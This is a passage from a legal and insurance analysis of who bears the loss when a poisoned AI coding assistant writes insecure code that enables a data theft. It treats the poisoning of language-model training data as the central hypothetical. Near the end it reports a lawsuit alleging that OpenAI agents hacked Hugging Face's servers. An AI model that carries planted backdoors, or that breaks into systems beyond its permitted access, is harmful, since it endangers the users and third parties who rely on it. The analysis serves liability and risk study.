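An anti-concurrent-causation clause lets the insurer avoid this argument. US property policies often exclude certain losses "regardless of any other cause or event" that contributed, in any order. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, insurers used such clauses to refuse claims for houses damaged by both wind, which the policies covered, and flooding, which they excluded. If the client's policy had such a clause for AI errors, the insurer would only have to show that the assistant's line contributed to the theft. Courts in some states, including California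 and Washington, generally will not let such a clause defeat a claim when a covered event was the efficient proximate cause.

### What if a state may be responsible?

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to more than 40,000 computers at the US drug company Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4 billion. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. Merck's property insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

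In *Merck v. Ace* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck. It held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover an attack on a company that supplied accounting software to ordinary businesses. The insurers would therefore have lost even if they had proved that Russia was responsible. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear an appeal.

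Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, had already ordered clearer wording. Standalone cyber policies that started or renewed from 31 March 2023 had to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security or ability to function, and had to include a sound method for deciding whether a state was responsible.

In 2021, the Lloyd's Market Association published model clauses that gave most weight to whether the government of the country where the affected computers were had blamed another state. If that government said nothing, the insurer had to prove responsibility with other evidence. A revised set in 2023 offered two versions. One lets both sides use any objectively reasonable evidence and leaves the burden of proof on the insurer. The other has no attribution provision.

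The theft of one company's customer data is far too small to trigger this exclusion, even if a foreign agency wrote the 20 files. The exclusion could apply if someone poisoned a base model that hospitals or power companies across a country relied on. The insurer would then have to connect the poison to a state, so doubt about who wrote it would help the policyholder. An anonymous account on a code host would be weak evidence of a state's involvement.

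### Has an insurer ever paid for poisoning?

Neither of Leung and colleagues' studies identifies a data poisoning claim that an insurer has paid or refused. This is weak evidence that no such claim exists, because the team had no access to insurers' files and most insurance disputes end privately. None of the dedicated AI products in the survey had a published record of losses. Armilla had been selling its liability cover for less than two policy years, and Munich Re does not publish separate figures for aiSure.

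Public records of AI incidents and lawsuits are a poor substitute:

- Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI, like the client, barely appear.
- According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025.
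- *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that lawsuits over frontier AI have roughly tripled since 2023, while business spending on access to the models has risen 25-fold.

The last two figures start from different years, and only the last accounts for growing use, so they don't necessarily conflict. Neither measures how often AI causes an insured loss. Lawsuits can come years after the events, and many losses never become public.

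Even court decisions may reveal little about causes. *Visible to the Court* (2026) examined US federal court opinions involving AI and found that the largest category, at about 40%, was technology the opinions described as AI without elaborating. An opinion that doesn't identify the type of system is unlikely to explain whether the system's training data were at fault.

Insurers need loss data to set prices. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for a year and receives no poisoning claims. At a 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% a year. If each claim would cost $5 million, the expected annual cost per policy could be anything from almost nothing to $15,000. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's safety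 reporting system. For poisoning, such a database would help only if someone had investigated the cause of each incident. Otherwise it would record insecure code or a data theft without showing whether poisoning caused it.

### Can the insurer recover the money?

After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation). The insurer gets no better rights than the policyholder had, so it faces the same burden of proof.

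An insurer can't recover money from the contributor without identifying them. US courts may let it sue an unnamed "John Doe" and demand account details from the code host, but the case can't proceed if those details are false. Even if the insurer identifies the contributor, they may be unable to repay much of the loss. Suppose the insurer has paid $2 million, has a 10% chance of identifying the contributor and a 50% chance of then winning, and could collect $50,000. The expected recovery is $2,500, far less than the investigation would cost. Insurers may therefore have little financial reason to find out who poisoned a model, even after paying for the damage.

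The client's insurer is more likely to pursue the vendor, which can be identified and has money and probably its own insurance. But any limit on liability that the client accepted when it bought the assistant would also bind the insurer. Leung and colleagues warn that the insurer's position is weaker if the contract disclaims the vendor's liability or lets the vendor withhold evidence after an incident, and they expect insurers to set their prices accordingly. After the theft, the client could also lose its own cover if it releases the vendor from liability without the insurer's consent.

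## When can a developer shift the loss to someone else?

If the client or its insurer demands payment, the vendor can try to pass the loss to the contributor, the base model's developer or a data supplier, or argue that the client should bear it. Proof of poisoning strengthens some of these attempts and weakens others.

### Does the vendor want poisoning to be proved?

Poisoning suggests that somebody else committed a crime. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) argues that poisoning a model is very likely "damage" under US computer-crime law, because it impairs the system's integrity or availability. Its example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from what users told it. Tay's users entered the poisoned data directly into Microsoft's system, whereas the contributor only published files, so it is harder to establish that the contributor committed a crime.

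But proof of poisoning also raises questions about how the vendor handled its data. *FALC* (2026), a model of AI investigations, treats poisoning as a crime of the data-preparation stage if someone altered the data after the developer acquired it, in which case the vendor would have to explain its own security. In the incident, the files were already poisoned when the vendor downloaded them, so it would have to explain why it didn't screen them.

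Proof of poisoning would help the vendor most if the attack was so well disguised that no reasonable screen would have caught it. Proof would help little if all 20 files openly switched off the certificate check, because a simple text search could have found them.

### When does a crime break the chain of causation?

Courts used to assume that nobody has to expect a deliberate crime. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline from a derailed tank car spread through a street, and a man ignited it with a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if the man had dropped the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire. Under that rule, the vendor would have a stronger defense if the 20 files were poison than if they were copies of a bad tutorial.

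Most courts now ask whether the crime was a danger the defendant should have guarded against. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator who went out and left a client's front door unlocked had to pay for what a thief took. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable because it had no reason to expect a fire.

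The order of events weakens the vendor's argument. An act normally breaks the chain of causation only if it comes after the defendant's carelessness, and the contributor uploaded the files before the vendor collected them. The vendor would do better to argue that it had no reason to expect poison and so wasn't careless, though this usually wouldn't help against a strict liability claim.

### What should the vendor have known?

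In the timeline used for the insurance claims, the vendor trained on the 20 files in March 2025, so a court would ask what a careful vendor would have known then. Lawyers and engineers had been discussing poisoning for years. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues examined how tort law might treat poisoning attacks and urged engineers to design systems with forensics in mind. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) asked whether a site that hosts models breaches a duty of care if it doesn't check them for tampering. By January 2025 AXA XL was advertising insurance against poisoned data.

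The vendor could argue that the danger of poisoning looked small, though it could not credibly claim that nobody had thought of it. Souly and colleagues did not report until October 2025 that 250 documents could be enough to poison a model, and Gao and colleagues published their test with 20 files in July 2026. The claimant would answer that Gao and colleagues used already known attacks, and would look up when each first appeared. A vendor that trains on unscreened public code today has a much weaker excuse.

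The claimant may not need to show that the vendor could foresee poisoning. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) argues that if a type of model is known to behave erratically, the harm is foreseeable even if the particular way it happens is not. It alludes to a "flaming rat disaster", as in *United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949), where a worker was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline near a lit heater. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, causing an explosion. The Mississippi court held the employer liable because a fire was foreseeable. A vendor can likewise foresee that a coding assistant will sometimes write insecure code, but a court might treat poisoning differently because it is a deliberate attack.

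Even a foreseeable danger does not oblige a company to take every precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss and P is the chance that the precaution would have prevented it. Suppose that a filter for code that disables certificate checks costs $5,000 and has a 1% chance of preventing a $2 million loss. P · L is $20,000, so leaving out the filter is careless. If people instead spent five minutes reading each of the 80,000 files, at $60 an hour, the review would cost $400,000. It would have to have a 20% chance of preventing the loss to be worth the money.

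Published warnings can count against the client too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that negligence claims against users of AI agents may become more relevant as people learn about the risks. A company that ships security code written by an AI assistant without reviewing it will find it harder each year to claim it didn't expect mistakes.

### California rules out one excuse

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". In the incident, this would cover the base model's developer, the vendor and the client.

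The section is short, and JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". Subdivision (c) lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that some other person or entity was at fault. The vendor could therefore still argue that:

- the assistant would have written the line without the 20 files
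- nobody could have expected the poison
- the programmer should have caught the mistake
- the contributor deserves most of the blame

The section may give defendants a new reason to allege poisoning, because blaming a criminal is not close to the excuse it bars, whereas saying the model simply learned bad behavior is. Claimants must otherwise prove much the same things as before. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that negligence still requires both actual and proximate cause.

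Evidence of someone else's fault can greatly reduce what a California defendant owes. A defendant is generally liable for all of the victim's financial loss, but only for its own share of other harm, such as distress. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a jury assigned 75% of the fault for an assault in a bar's car park to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim. If a jury divided the fault among the contributor, the vendor and the client in the same proportions, and the customers proved $1 million of distress, the vendor would owe $200,000 and the client $50,000. The customers could collect the other $750,000 only from the contributor. States differ on whether a jury can assign fault to an unidentified person.

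An early lawsuit that relies on the section concerns hacking by AI agents, not poisoning. In September 2026 the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The complaint says that about 700 agents took part (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The group wants an injunction and no damages, so the case is unlikely to settle how companies should divide a loss. The suit also alleges actual knowledge or "willful blindness" by OpenAI's staff (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). That would be hard to allege against a vendor that had unknowingly downloaded poisoned files.

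### Dividing the loss between the vendor and the base model's developer

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a component can be intangible, so a base model is plausibly a component of the assistant. Article 8 makes the vendor liable for a defective assistant even if the base model caused the defect. The base model's developer is also liable if its model was defective and made the assistant defective. The injured person can then claim the whole loss from either company, and under Article 13 neither company can reduce its liability by blaming the contributor.

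| Source of the fault | Vendor | Base model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's 20 files | Liable | Probably not liable |
| Poison in the base model's pretraining data | Liable, but can seek repayment from the developer | Liable |
| Either of these, but nobody can tell which | Liable | Not liable unless someone proves a defect in the base model or a court presumes one |

If nobody can tell where the fault came from, the vendor therefore has to pay.

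The base model's developer might argue that fine-tuning created a new product. The directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control as a manufacturer. Unless a safety rule sets another threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

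However, a change that the original maker authorised or consented to counts as within its control. A developer that licenses its model for fine-tuning has arguably consented to the resulting changes, so it may lose the defence that the fault arose after release. It is unsettled how far a court would take this argument.

A company that modifies a product has a defence if the fault lies in a part that its changes did not affect. Such a part is easy to identify in a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but harder to identify in a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change the model's activity almost everywhere. The company would have a stronger case if it showed that the trigger also works on the base model before fine-tuning.

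After paying, the vendor can seek contribution, which is repayment from others liable for the same loss. Article 14 leaves the details to national law, and most US states have their own rules. The vendor would have to prove that the base model's developer was also liable. Like its own victims, it would need evidence that another company holds, in this case the pretraining data.

### What contracts can change

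A company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive, but companies can divide the loss among themselves. A software maker can also give up its right to recover from the maker of a faulty component if the component maker is a small enterprise.

The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) says in a draft bill that leading developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to companies that can do little to test or safeguard the models. The group wants to change the law, and its claim is weak evidence of what any particular contract contains.

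An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's loss, and its wording determines how much the vendor has to prove. If the base model's developer promised to cover "any claim arising from use of the model", the vendor might not have to explain the fault. If the promise covers only claims caused by defects in the base model, the vendor has to trace the fault to the base model. A cap on liability can matter more than either wording. If the client agreed that the vendor would owe at most a year's fees, say $60,000, the client can't recover the rest of a $2 million loss from the vendor even with perfect evidence. Courts usually enforce such caps between businesses, though English courts can strike out unreasonable ones in standard terms.

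Public code often comes with a licence that disclaims all warranties and liability. The MIT licence, one of the most common, supplies software "as is". Such a disclaimer would help someone who wrote a bad tutorial, but it would probably not protect the contributor if someone proved a deliberate attack, because courts generally refuse to let people contract out of liability for intentional harm.

### When one of several suppliers was the source

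Suppose the vendor had instead bought its files from three data suppliers, mixed them and kept no record of who supplied which. One supplier sold it the 20 poisoned files. US courts have two doctrines for victims who cannot tell which defendant harmed them.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. California's highest court required each shooter to prove that the pellet came from the other's gun, and held both liable because neither could.

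Both hunters in *Summers* had been careless, but two of the three suppliers may have done nothing wrong. The rule would fit better if all three had promised to screen their files and none had done so. The claimant would also normally have to sue everyone who might be responsible. In *Sindell*, about 200 companies had made DES, and the court refused to apply the rule to the few the claimant had sued. Everyone in *Summers* also knew that a pellet had caused the injury, so the rule would not help a claimant prove that the 20 files, rather than ordinary careless code, caused the line.

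*Sindell* used market shares instead, which worked because every company's DES carried about the same risk. Training files don't:

| Supplier | Files supplied | Poisoned files | Share of the loss by market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 15,000 | 0 | 18.75% |
| C | 5,000 | 20 | 6.25% |

Supplier C would pay the least even though it provided all the poison. New York's highest court rejected market-share liability for similar reasons in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), a case brought by relatives of people killed with handguns. The court noted that guns are not interchangeable and that their makers did not all market them the same way. A record of each file's source would be far more useful to the vendor than either doctrine.

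### The US argument over who should pay

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration favoured lawsuits over new safety rules. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to let the government become a "liability shield" for AI companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Bessent also told Congress creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". In November a White House task force proposed at least 12 months of leniency for companies that report security incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The proposal concerns regulators, so it would not protect the vendor from a private lawsuit.

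The administration has not settled whether developers or the companies that use their models should pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that there are few precedents and that both influence how a model behaves. Several proposals would give clearer answers:

- **The AI LEAD Act**, a 2025 bill, would apply product liability law to AI developers. Companies that deploy a system could also be liable if they modified or misused it, but Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that they could seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent.
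- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.
- **A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy** would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
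- **A model state bill** from the Future of Life Institute would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless a third party had substantially altered the model.

In the incident, the exception in the model bill could move the loss from the base model's developer to the vendor. The CLAIM Act would make it pointless for a developer to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the poison. Liability without fault still normally requires proof that the product caused the harm, so these proposals would help a claimant more if they can show that the assistant wrote the line.

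Federal law could also have displaced California's section. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December, none of which would override stronger state laws.

### Where the loss comes to rest

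Suppose the theft costs the client $2 million in compensation and repairs. The client's cyber insurance covers everything above the first $100,000. The vendor broke its promise of secure suggestions, but the contract caps its liability at $60,000. The vendor has errors and omissions insurance and pays the first $50,000 of any claim itself. Nobody identifies the contributor. The client's insurer keeps whatever the vendor pays.

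| Party | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Client | $100,000 |
| Client's insurer | $1,840,000 |
| Vendor | $50,000 |
| Vendor's insurer | $10,000 |
| Base model's developer | $0 |
| Contributor | $0 |

Proof that the 20 files caused the line would change these figures only if it also identified a contributor with money. Without the cap, the client's insurer could try to recover its full $1.9 million from the vendor, and most of the loss might shift to the vendor's insurer.

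If the client had no insurance, it would bear $1.94 million itself. If that bankrupted the client, the customers would receive little compensation. The EU's directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for people injured by defective products when the liable companies are insolvent, but customers would not qualify if an intruder only copied their data.
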